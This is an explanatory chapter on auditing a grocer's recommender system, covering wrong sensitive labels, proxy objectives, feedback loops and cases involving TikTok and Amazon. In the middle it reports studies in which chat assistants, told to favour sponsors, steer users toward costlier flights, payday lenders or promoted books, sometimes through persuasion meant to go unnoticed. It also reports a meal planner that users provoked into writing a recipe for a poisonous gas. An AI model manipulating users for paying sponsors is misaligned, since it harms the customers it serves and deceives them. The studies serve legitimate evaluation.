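A profile can keep a label after the customer's circumstances have changed. Gillian Brockell, a video editor at The Washington Post, had a stillborn son on 1 December 2018. Later that month she wrote an open letter to technology companies, which GeekWire reported on and the NZ Herald reprinted. She described coming home from hospital to the same maternity ads as before. When she marked them as not relevant, she began to see ads for nursing bras and strollers, as if she had given birth to a healthy baby. She blamed her answer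 for the change, but the software may have just tracked her due date. She had also looked for a setting to block parenting ads and had not found one. Rob Goldman, then a vice-president at Facebook, replied that the setting existed but still needed improvement.

Her account is one person's experience, but *Pregnancy loss and unethical algorithms* (Golpayegani, 2021) describes the same asymmetry more generally. A few searches or a newly installed app are enough to start the baby ads, but searches about pregnancy loss and membership of support groups don't stop them. About one in four pregnancies ends in loss, so a system that detects pregnancies early will often encounter this case. A shop that infers pregnancy from purchases also can't tell whether a customer who stops buying baby products has lost the baby or may just have switched shops.

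A privacy researcher, Wolfie Christl, found a file on the website of Xandr, Microsoft's advertising platform, that revealed the scale of hidden labelling. The Markup's *From Heavy Purchasers of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression Prone* (2023) analysed its 650,000 rows, most of which name an "audience segment", a group of people whom advertisers can pay to reach. The segments came from 93 suppliers and included heavy buyers of pregnancy tests, people prone to depression and households in "Tough Times". Some rows only list words that keep ads away from unsuitable pages, and the file dates from May 2021, so the number of labels in use today may be quite different. The file names no individuals, so nobody can use it to check how accurate the labels were.

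Paul Bowers asked the grocery chain Food Lion for his data and received a 32-page file that placed his household in a segment called "Tough Times". Experian, the credit agency behind the label, had described this group as older, lower-income single people, typically in inner-city apartments. Bowers is married and told The Markup that the income figures were "way off". He suspected that the mistake came from the shop's location in a low-income area. If he hadn't requested the file, he would have had no way to know about the label or dispute it.

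### Why mistakes persist

If Ruth buys nappies for her sister's baby, the grocer's system may start to treat her as a parent. Ruth only sees more baby products, which could just as well be a seasonal promotion. An engineer who opens her profile sees a list of numbers, none labelled "parent". If she buys a second pack for her sister, the system logs a successful recommendation and strengthens the inference. If she ignores the baby products and buys her usual oat milk, sales don't fall and nothing prompts anyone to investigate.

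The system in effect treats her continued shopping as agreement with its guess, but Target's experience shows that this is a mistake. A Target executive told Duhigg that some women reacted badly to obvious pregnancy offers, so the company placed advertisements for lawn mowers next to those for nappies. Women then used the baby coupons as long as they thought nobody had spied on them. A system that learned from coupon use would have recorded these women as satisfied, even though they accepted the offers only while they did not know what Target had inferred. Salem similarly said he was less likely to shop at Kroger after reading his profile.

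### Notices, data requests and editable profiles

Many platforms offer a notice headed "Why am I seeing this?" Such an explanation is faithful if it names what caused the recommendation, and useful if the customer can act on it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* that the notices on Facebook and TikTok give only broad categories and don't show how much each category counted. "Based on your recent purchases" is true of nearly everything the grocer recommends, and it wouldn't tell Ruth that the system has inferred that she has a baby.

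A notice can also describe an advertiser's choices accurately but leave out why an ad reached someone. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, removed options for targeting people by health causes, religion, politics or sexual orientation. Yet Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which ads reached people in patterns that matched their private traits, even when the advertiser's settings were neutral, because the delivery software had learned who responds to which ads. An incomplete notice may be worse than none. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), an audit of Facebook's ad explanations and controls, cites research in which people who received incomplete or incorrect explanations made up their own, were reluctant to suspect a software error, and then chose the wrong settings.

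The grocer can test its own notices by removing the data a notice cites from a copy of the customer's profile and running the recommender again. If the notice reads "because you bought cat food" and the product keeps its place in the recommendations after that purchase is removed, other data was enough to put it there and the notice is at best incomplete.

Better notices are possible, at least as a design. Wu and colleagues created a mock-up with an icon showing which kind of data contributed most to each recommendation, a setting that gives recent behaviour more or less weight than old behaviour, and a diary linking a user's actions to later changes in what appears. The 19 people they interviewed said the features helped them understand and influence the system. But no real recommender ran behind the mock-up, so the study couldn't test whether the explanations were faithful. It also can't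 show how many customers would open the settings in everyday use.

Data access requests go further, and they are how both Bowers and Salem discovered their labels. They depend on the customer suspecting that there is something to ask for, however, and Consumer Reports found that many of the Kroger shoppers it interviewed didn't know that the chain collected such information. They also depend on where the customer lives, since only some American states require companies to answer. (EU law adds a right to an explanation for certain automated decisions.)

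A customer who sees the labels in her profile can still be left without an explanation of how the company uses each one. Salem learned that Kroger had his income wrong, but not whether the figure had ever affected an offer. If the profile is a vector, the customer might receive 256 numbers she can't interpret.

Correcting a profile is harder than seeing it. Kroger corrects errors when customers ask. But in a statement reported in NewsChannel 5's *Consumer Reports look at the real prices of store loyalty programs*, it said that it does "not affirmatively correct" demographic data from outside suppliers because it doesn't rely on that data. In the same statement, Kroger said demographic data is helpful for deciding which customers see which offers. Kroger has a reason to check the data if it affects offers, and little reason to keep it otherwise. Kroger also told Salem that his report may have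 gone to more than 50 companies, and a correction at Kroger wouldn't necessarily reach any of them.

Editable text profiles come closest to solving the problem, because the customer can read the inference and change it in the same place. But when Öncel and colleagues tested their research system, they had a language model make the edits, and it removed each concept along with every indirect reference to it. A customer may delete "has a baby" but leave "buys size 2 nappies", and the system could infer the baby again.

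The research system can also use a vector computed from a customer's past behaviour, which makes recommendations more accurate for people with a history. If a company showed customers the text but relied on the vector, editing the text would not change their recommendations. Even an edit that worked could disappear overnight if the company rebuilds its profiles from purchases. Before advertising an editable profile, the grocer should make an edit as an ordinary customer would, wait for the next rebuild and check whether the change is still there.

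### Auditing a sample of profiles

The grocer can realistically check a sample of its profiles, since one employee spending five minutes on each of 400 profiles would need about 33 hours.

1. **Find the sensitive inferences.** Staff search the stored labels and text profiles for anything about health, pregnancy, addiction or money. To check vectors, they recruit customers who are willing to disclose a trait and test whether a simple model can predict it from the vector. If it can, the profile contains that information even though nobody gave it a name.
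2. **Sample the customers who carry each label.** A random sample of all customers isn't enough. In the base-rate example, 400 random customers would include only about 27 flagged ones, seven of them correctly. Sampling 400 flagged customers would show the share of correct labels to within about four percentage points.
3. **Ask those customers.** The grocer shows them their profile behind a login and asks which lines are right, wrong or out of date, and which they didn't expect. Taking part must be voluntary, and the message inviting them shouldn't mention the label, because someone else in the household may read it. People who reply may differ from those who don't, so the grocer should report the response rate next to the result.
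4. **Date each label.** Staff record when the latest supporting evidence arrived and when the label will expire. A pregnancy label needs an end date from the day the system creates it, and a way for the customer to end it sooner.
5. **Trace what each label does.** Staff list every system and outside company that receives it. They then remove the label from copies of the sampled profiles and compare the recommendations before and after.
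6. **Correct some errors and look again.** After the next retraining, staff check whether the corrections have survived, both in the grocer's own systems and in any copies it has sent out.

Managers should decide before the audit what share of wrong labels they would accept for each use, because afterwards it's tempting to accept whatever share the audit finds. A label that only changes the order in which biscuits are shown can be wrong quite often, but one that affects credit, insurance or access to an offer needs much stronger evidence. The table lists the main signs of failure.

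| Sign of failure | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Most customers with a sensitive label say it is wrong | The condition is rare or the evidence is weak | Stop using the label wherever a mistake could hurt someone |
| A label is still active long after the last evidence for it | Nobody set an expiry date | Delete it and set expiry dates for all similar labels |
| Recommendations stay the same without the label | The label has no effect, or other data carries the same information | Delete the label, then test whether the system can still infer the trait |
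| A corrected label comes back | The system infers it again from old purchases | Block the inference itself and keep the customer's correction |
| The reason in a notice makes no difference to the recommendation | The notice is not faithful | Rewrite the notice or withdraw it |
| Staff can't say who receives a label | Nobody tracks data after it leaves the grocer | Stop sharing it until someone can |

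## Checking what the system maximises and how it changes customers

Whether the grocer uses an accurate profile of Ruth in her interest depends on the system's objective, the quantity it is designed to increase. Ideally this would be the customer's benefit, but the grocer's logs don't record whether Ruth is better off. Companies therefore use a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for that benefit such as clicks or sales.

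*Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers have little say in what the system maximises. They take part mainly through their behaviour, and only in the ways the designers chose to measure. Ruth can ignore a curry kit, but she has no way to tell the grocer that its system is counting the wrong thing.

### Why the sugary drink comes first

A simple ranking formula multiplies the chance that a customer buys a product by the profit the grocer makes on it:

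score = probability of purchase × margin

Suppose the system has two drinks to rank for Ruth.

- Sugary drink: 0.05 × €0.80 = €0.040
- Unsweetened drink: 0.04 × €0.50 = €0.020

The score is the profit the grocer can expect from showing the drink once. The sugary drink earns twice as much, so it ranks higher, although nobody at the grocer decided to favour sugar. The formula doesn't include health, so health can't affect the order, even if the predictions become more accurate. With equal margins of €0.50, the sugary drink would still win by €0.025 to €0.020 because customers are more likely to buy it.

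The grocer could subtract a health cost from the margin on sugary drinks. With the original margins, the order changes once that cost exceeds €0.40 a bottle, since 0.05 × (€0.80 − €0.40) is €0.020. Someone has to choose the figure and defend it to colleagues who will see sales of a profitable product fall. Leaving the cost out is also a choice, because it sets the cost at zero.

### When choices mislead a well-meaning system

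A system that gives customers what they choose may not give them what they want, even when the company cares only about their happiness. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains this with the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host sees the empty bowl and refills it, but the guest was hoping the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

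Their model describes a person scrolling through items on a platform as two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, which happens with probability *p*. The authors call this the content's "moreishness". The reflective self gains a value *v* from each item for as long as it is interested, and after each item it wants to continue with probability *q*. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time. The model then gives two averages:

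benefit to the person = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

number of items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session the person wants. The second covers the part after she has had enough, when impulse keeps her there and she gains nothing more but still loses time. With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, she wants five items on average, and more moreish content has the following effect:

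| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed | Benefit to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

If moreishness rises above 5/6, a visit would leave the user worse off, so she stops coming. The platform's engagement figures would rise steadily until she quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing the platform can vary, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit.

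Better content can produce the same session length. If none of the content is moreish but it holds her interest for longer (*q* = 0.9), she again views ten items and gains a benefit of 10. The platform observes ten items either way, so it can't tell the two cases apart.

This theory is about browsing, and it assumes that people foresee their own lapses well enough to stay away. Buying groceries costs money and usually takes more thought than watching one more video, so a purchase is probably better evidence of what someone wants. But the grocer's log records both Ruth's weekly order of oat milk and a chocolate bar she can add with one tap at the checkout as sales, although the oat milk is more like the salad and the chocolate is more like the crisps.

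### What people say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between what Twitter users choose and what they say they want. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the platform's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. Participants saw both sets in a mixed order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

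Users rated the tweets the algorithm picked only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological list, a tiny difference (the standard deviation measures how widely ratings normally vary). They rated the political tweets it picked 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets expressed far more anger. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. A company that looked only at time spent would have recorded a success, and one that looked only at users' overall ratings would have missed the problem with political tweets. The grocer should therefore compare sales and satisfaction separately for each kind of product.

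Asking people what they want has its own problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what participants said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with more tweets might do better. Shoppers may also ask for vegetables because they feel they ought to eat them. A survey answer isn't necessarily a better guide to what shoppers want than a purchase, but the grocer can investigate where the two disagree.

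### Recommendations that someone has paid for

Suppliers can also pay to change the ranking. If the maker of the unsweetened drink gives the grocer €0.60 for every sale, that drink's score becomes 0.04 × (€0.50 + €0.60) = €0.044, and it overtakes the sugary one. This payment favours the healthier drink, but a payment for the sugary drink would raise its score in the same way.

It is harder to notice what a shopping assistant maximises, because it also writes the reasons for its recommendations. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged the models to favour airlines that paid the company commission, but didn't require it. When the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the alternative, 18 of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 28% of trials and Grok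 4.1 Fast in 83%. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers whose messages implied a privileged job and 49% of those whose messages implied a disadvantaged one, so a customer's inferred income affected how well the assistant served them.

All these models now have successors, and one could argue that they only did what the company suggested, which is a good reason to check those suggestions. A sentence in an assistant's instructions can change its objective without retraining, so anyone allowed to edit those instructions has as much influence over customers as the engineers who set the ranking formula.

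Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment with ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. The openly available models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. When the customer asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero respectively. Few customers will know to ask for a table, but the grocer could make its assistant show one by default. This wouldn't help if every sponsored option was harmful. When the user was in financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials.

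The researchers also found how easily a company could clear its own assistant by mistake. In their first attempt, some of the models grading the answers reached their output limit before giving a verdict. This made the rate of sponsored recommendations appear to be 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%. Before trusting a low figure, the grocer should have a person read some of the conversations and check the grades.

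Sponsored advice also influences people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading chat models. The researchers had randomly made one in five books "sponsored", so a participant choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

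| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chat assistant's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat assistant told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

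Moving from search to chat made no significant difference by itself, but instructing the assistants to persuade did. The drop that came with the label was small enough to be due to chance. The assistants' success was more closely associated with how they treated the other books, which they described flatly or with warnings, than with praise for the sponsored ones. A grocer that checks only whether each statement about a sponsored product is true could therefore miss most of the persuasion.

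These percentages are weaker evidence of harm than they seem. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the assistant had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. After learning about the promotion, about 5% of the persuaded participants changed their minds, compared with 1% in the search group. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were presumably no worse than the rest. Participants also didn't spend their own money. The experiment shows how much an assistant can steer people's choices, but it doesn't measure what they lose when the sponsored product is more expensive or less suitable.

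Some assistants already present product recommendations as personal preferences. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 responses to product questions. It found that ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of its responses that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. A confident "I'd buy this one" may therefore not reflect a stable judgement, although the changes aren't evidence of sponsorship.

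The figures companies use to judge advertising don't show how it changes customers. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes an advertising system in Microsoft's assistant Copilot that first looks for moments when an ad is unlikely to harm the user's experience. In a 20-day live test, the system raised a standard measure of advertising revenue by 22% and ad coverage by 74%. Both figures could rise whether users bought better or worse products.

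### How a feedback loop preserves an early mistake

Even with a good objective, a recommender can learn the wrong thing from data it helped to create. Suppose customers like two soups equally and click on each 10% of the time. The grocer shows each one 100 times. The first gets 12 clicks and the second gets 8, so the system estimates click rates of 12% and 8%. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

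If the system now shows only the leading soup, its estimate for that soup improves. After another 1,000 views and 100 clicks, the estimate is 112 ÷ 1,100 = 10.2%, which is nearly right. But the second soup gets no more views, so its estimate stays at 8%. Retraining can't correct this error because the log contains no new data about the second soup, so the first soup keeps its lead indefinitely. An engineer who checked the predictions against the clicks would find them accurate for everything the system shows.

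The solution is to keep occasionally showing the item that appears less popular. If the second soup gets 5% of the next 10,000 views, it should collect about 50 more clicks, which raises its estimated click rate to 58 ÷ 600 = 9.7%. If the soup really is less popular, with a true click rate of 8%, showing it those 500 times would lose the grocer only about 10 clicks out of 1,000.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this process across a whole community. Because they had created the users, they knew everyone's true tastes. They trained several types of recommender on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. Users' behaviour became more alike, but the items suited them no better. The result depends on the researchers' assumptions about how people choose, so it shows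 only that the effect is possible. Measuring its size in a real shop requires field data.

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) reports a randomised experiment on more than a million customers of a large North American retailer. Recommendations based on what other customers had viewed or bought concentrated total sales on fewer products. Individual customers didn't necessarily buy a narrower range, and some bought a wider one, but they tended to discover the same new products as everyone else. Niche products sold more than before but lost market share because popular products gained more.

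The Netflix model by Zielnicki and colleagues appears to point the other way, since it predicts that replacing the current recommender with a list of popular titles would make viewing less diverse. The results differ because Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with none, while Zielnicki and colleagues compared them with a cruder kind. Neither result shows that concentration harms customers, but both suggest that a company's claim about diversity means little unless the company says what it compared its recommender with.

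### Recommendations that change what people like

In the soup example, tastes stay the same. But a customer who sees sweet drinks every day may come to prefer them, and the system's predictions would then look more accurate.

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a recommendation changes how much people like something they have just experienced. Participants saw a rating, presented as a prediction of their own opinion, before watching a television programme or reading jokes. The researchers had secretly raised or lowered some of these predictions, and participants' ratings moved in the same direction. For the jokes, changing the prediction by one star moved ratings by about a third of a star. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. The effect was weaker when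 people had reason to doubt the system.

The same team's *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) found a similar effect on the price people would pay for songs. Each extra star raised that price by roughly 12% to 17%. The effect persisted when participants had to listen to a sample first, so unfamiliarity with the songs doesn't fully explain it.

Anchoring also makes the system look more accurate than it is. If it predicts four stars for a sauce that Ruth would otherwise give three, she may give it about 3.3. The logged error is then about 0.7 stars, although the real error was one star. But these experiments measured opinions within a session, so they can't show whether repeated recommendations permanently change someone's tastes.

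*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to look for lasting changes in people's preferences before launch. The concern is that a system trained to maximise engagement over a long period gains an incentive to change people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Engineers first train a model on old logs to predict how preferences develop under different recommendations. They then simulate the new recommender and compare the predicted preferences with a baseline they consider safe, such as how preferences would have changed without the system. Finally, they train the recommender with a penalty for moving preferences too far from that baseline.

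For the grocer, the model might predict that sugary drinks will rise from 20% of a customer's drinks to 22% over a year without personalised recommendations, but to 30% with them. The system would account for eight percentage points of the rise, and the penalty would outweigh what the system gained by causing them. In the researchers' experiments, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

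Those users were simulated, however, and real logs may contain too little variety for the method to predict what an unfamiliar recommender would do. The baseline is also debatable, because no shop presents its goods neutrally, and a customer trying to eat less meat may welcome recommendations that change her habits. The method can estimate how much a recommender would change customers, but the grocer has to decide which changes are acceptable.

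### The European Commission's finding on TikTok

The most prominent case of a recommender allegedly harming people through repetition is TikTok's "For You" feed, an endless stream of personalised short videos. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that the feed breaks the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce such risks. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feedback loop in which interacting with one type of video brings more of the same. The Commission says these "rabbit holes" can damage mental health, especially among children and vulnerable adults, when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image.

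*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose to focus on videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. Officials said such videos could seem harmless individually but do damage in a chain of hundreds or thousands. According to the Commission, TikTok's technique for mixing in other subjects is ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for instead of signals such as how long they watch.

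TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The company can still examine and challenge the evidence before any final decision. Outsiders can't fully judge the dispute, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

TikTok's own risk report for 2025 has one weakness that doesn't depend on those methods. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that the company supported its rating of the remaining risk with figures on how many rule-breaking videos it removed. The mixing technique deals with videos that break no rules, so removals can't show whether it works. In effect, TikTok also chose a poor proxy for safety. The grocer could make the same mistake by counting product recalls as evidence that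 it doesn't push slimming products at someone with an eating disorder.

### Why other experiments found small effects

Several large experiments have found that recommendations have little effect on people's opinions. *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025, including Chaney and Stewart, who had worked on the earlier simulations) describes four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site resembling YouTube. Participants watched real political videos and received either balanced or slanted recommendations. Even heavily slanted recommendations had only limited effects on their policy views. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on the Facebook and Instagram feeds that ran for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps. They also note that many people reach extreme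 YouTube channels through subscriptions and outside links, which suggests that these viewers were already looking for such channels.

These are good reasons to doubt that a recommender can easily turn an ordinary viewer into an extremist. They apply less to the TikTok finding, which concerns mood and body image, and to people who watch similar videos for weeks. A short experiment that assigns recommendations at random can isolate their immediate effect, but it can't detect an effect that takes months to build up.

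Experiments of this size also struggle to detect harm to a small group. Suppose slanted recommendations had a large effect on 1% of people, shifting them by one standard deviation, and no effect on anyone else. The average would shift by 0.01 standard deviations. Even if all 9,000 people were split into two equal groups in a single experiment, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations between the groups.

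Under the Commission's approach, by contrast, investigators follow what the feed shows after a user lingers on sad videos. They can find out whether the feed keeps showing such videos and whether the safeguards interrupt the repetition. These tests don't show how many users have this experience or how they would have felt with a different feed. Answering those questions requires comparing similar people who received different recommendations over a long period, which usually only the company can do.

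### Tests the grocer can run

The cheapest test is randomised exposure, which fills a small share of recommendation slots with products chosen at random. Doing this with 1% of the grocer's 60 million daily recommendations gives 600,000 random views a day. Across 20,000 products, that is 30 views each, or 900 a month, which is enough to estimate a click rate of around 10% to within about two percentage points. Comparing these results with the system's own estimates will reveal products like the second soup. The grocer has to draw from the whole catalogue, since retrieval may already have dropped the products in question, but should leave out anything that could be dangerous for the customer.

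Random views correct errors about products, but to learn how the system changes customers, the grocer needs a long-term holdout, a group that keeps getting unpersonalised recommendations while everyone else gets the new system. Wayfair ran a comparison like this for almost two years. The grocer could show 1% of its customers, or 20,000 people, a list of best sellers for a year and compare their purchases with everyone else's.

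Counting the customers whose weekly spending rose by at least €50 is a far better way to detect overspending than comparing averages. In the earlier example, 1% of customers overspent by €50 a week, which raised the average by €0.50. If customers' average weekly spending varies with a standard deviation of €60, the average for a group of 20,000 will typically be off by about €0.42 through chance alone, so a gap of €0.50 could easily be due to chance. Now suppose 2% of the holdout group increase their spending by at least €50 for reasons unrelated to the recommender. That is 400 people, give or take about 20. With the recommender, the figure would be 3%, or 600 people in a group of the same size, and chance could hardly explain a difference of 200. The grocer should make the same count for alcohol, sugary drinks and any other product where a large increase would be worrying.

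A holdout can't detect changes that reach both groups. If suppliers sweeten their recipes because sweet products rank well, customers in the holdout group will find the same sweeter products on sale.

A company must not withhold a safety fix from some of its users, as TikTok did. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report on a confidential company document. In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop harmful content from flooding users' feeds, but it left 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year to see whether the safer feed would make the app less "sticky". The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's review found that 73% of the videos he saw in his last two weeks had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but didn't break its rules,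 and almost 10% did. The document doesn't establish that the old feed caused his death.

*Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that two American senators have demanded to know why the company included minors in such groups. TikTok told Bloomberg that it continues to invest significantly in safety. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) describes New York's lawsuit, which makes the related allegation that thousands of users who tried to switch on safety features, including one that resets recommendations, received versions that did nothing.

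The grocer can avoid this by withholding only personalisation from the holdout group. Everyone in the group should keep every allergy filter and spending limit that other customers have. Staff should also decide in advance which result would end the test early, and check for it every week. If the grocer must compare two versions of a safeguard, it can test both on simulated customers first.

The grocer can test a shopping assistant by running the same 500 requests with and without the instructions that favour sponsors. If the assistant chooses more expensive or less suitable products with those instructions, the sponsorship is making its recommendations worse for customers. Staff should also compare what the assistant writes about the products it doesn't recommend, because Salvi and colleagues found most of the persuasion there.

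The last test sets surveys against clicks. A week after delivery, the grocer asks a random sample of customers whether they are glad they bought a particular product. With 400 answers for each type of product, the result is accurate to within about five percentage points, provided that the people who reply resemble those who don't. Suppose Ruth has a 6% chance of buying crisps and a 5% chance of buying cat food, and that 55% of crisp buyers and 97% of cat food buyers are glad they bought them. Multiplying the two figures gives the chance of a purchase she won't regret:

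- Crisps: 0.06 × 0.55 = 0.033
- Cat food: 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.049

The crisps lead on sales, but the cat food leads once regret is counted. The grocer could replace the probability of purchase in its ranking formula with the figure that counts regret. If the grocer finds such a reversal and keeps training on sales alone, each new version of the system will learn to sell more of what customers wish they hadn't bought.

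## Finding dangerous products and customers at special risk

Surveys and holdout groups can detect harm that is common enough to measurably change their results, but are much less useful for rare harm. Two kinds of rare harm need separate searches. Some recommendations are dangerous to anyone who follows them, such as one for a phone charger that can catch fire. Others are harmless to nearly everyone but harmful to a particular person, such as a wine offer to someone recovering from alcohol addiction.

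Accuracy figures hide both dangerous products and customers at special risk. If 60 of the grocer's 60 million daily recommendations were dangerous, 99.9999% would still be safe. The wine offer may even improve the figures, because the system records a correct prediction if the customer gives in and buys the wine.

Staff can look for dangerous products in the catalogue without knowing anything about the customers. But to recognise the wine offer as harmful, they need to know something about the recipient that she may not want a grocer to know.

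### How purchase records assemble a harmful set

Shops can generate rows such as "Frequently bought together" from purchase records alone. A common measure is lift, which compares the buyers of one product with customers in general:

lift = share of product A's buyers who also buy B ÷ share of all customers who buy B

Suppose 1% of the grocer's customers buy empty jars, but 60% of those who buy pectin, a setting agent for jam, also buy jars. The lift is 60, so the software shows jars next to pectin. It has put together a jam-making kit from purchase counts alone. If people were buying a product to hurt themselves, the same formula would put together the items they needed.

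Rarely bought products carry the most risk, because a few customers determine the result. Suppose 50 people a year buy a chemical, 40 for ordinary reasons and 10 to harm themselves. Eight of those 10 also buy a second product, which only 1% of customers buy. At that rate, we would expect 0.4 of the other 40 to buy it.

(8 + 0.4) ÷ 50 = 16.8%, a lift of about 17

The system now shows the second product to everyone who opens the chemical's page, including people who didn't know that anyone used the two together, and each extra sale strengthens the link between the two products.

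### The lawsuit against Amazon

The families of four people aged 17 to 27 who died by suicide in 2020 and 2021 allege that Amazon's recommendations did something similar. The Washington Supreme Court's *Ruth Scott et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026) sets out their claims. All four had bought the same hazardous chemical on Amazon's website. The families say that the site recommended other products alongside it that would assist a suicide, in rows headed "Customers who viewed this item also viewed" and "Frequently bought together", and that Amazon emailed reminders to people who had looked at the chemical.

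The families say that parents had been reporting such deaths to Amazon's customer service since 2018, and that Amazon deleted one-star reviews in which relatives described them. eBay stopped selling the chemical in 2019 and Etsy in 2020, and one of Amazon's suppliers later withdrew it, but Amazon allegedly kept selling other brands without checking buyers' ages. The court had no evidence about how Amazon computes its rows, so purchase statistics are only a plausible explanation for what the families describe.

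Amazon asked the courts to dismiss the case before anyone gathered evidence. It argued that the danger was obvious or known, and that a shop isn't liable when customers misuse a product that has no defect. It said there was no "principled basis" for deciding how much misuse should require a shop to stop selling a product, and warned that juries would make that choice. It also cited a 1930 ruling to argue that a suicide breaks the legal link between the seller's conduct and the death. The trial court let the case continue, an appeals court sided with Amazon in 2024, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision on 19 February 2026.

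The justices held that suicide does not automatically break the chain of causation, that Amazon owes its customers reasonable care, and that the families had alleged enough to pursue a negligence claim. At this stage the court had to assume that the allegations were true. It did not decide whether they are, whether Amazon was negligent, or whether a recommender contributed to anyone's death. Whether the company could have foreseen these deaths is a question for a jury, and Amazon can still raise misuse as a defence.

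The majority treated the recommendations as one of several sales practices. Justice González, who agreed with the result, wrote separately about the algorithm and saw no difference between marketing these products together online and putting them side by side on a shelf. González added that a jury could find Amazon's conduct reckless or intentional if the families prove their case. This separate opinion doesn't bind other courts.

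Amazon's question about how much misuse is too much is a fair one for a shop deciding whether to sell a product, but it is much easier to answer when deciding whether to recommend one. If the grocer sells 50 units of the chemical a year at a profit of €4 each, and recommendations account for a quarter of those sales, the grocer would lose €50 a year by no longer recommending it. Customers with an ordinary use for the chemical could still find it by searching. One credible report of a death is enough reason to stop recommending it while staff decide whether to keep selling it.

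### A meal planner with no human review

A language model can recommend a dangerous combination of products without any purchase records. In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave offered an online meal planner that wrote recipes from whatever ingredients a customer entered. In August, The Guardian reported that people had begun entering household products that weren't food, and the planner wrote recipes for those too. At least one of these recipes would have produced a poisonous gas. A notice told customers that no human reviewed the recipes, and the company complained that a small minority had used the tool inappropriately.

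The company had a point, since many of these users were trying to provoke the planner and presumably didn't intend to eat the results. But a supermarket knows which of its products are food, so the planner could have been set to reject everything else. The notice left customers to check the results themselves, which did little to protect those who couldn't recognize a dangerous mixture.

### Products that fail safety tests

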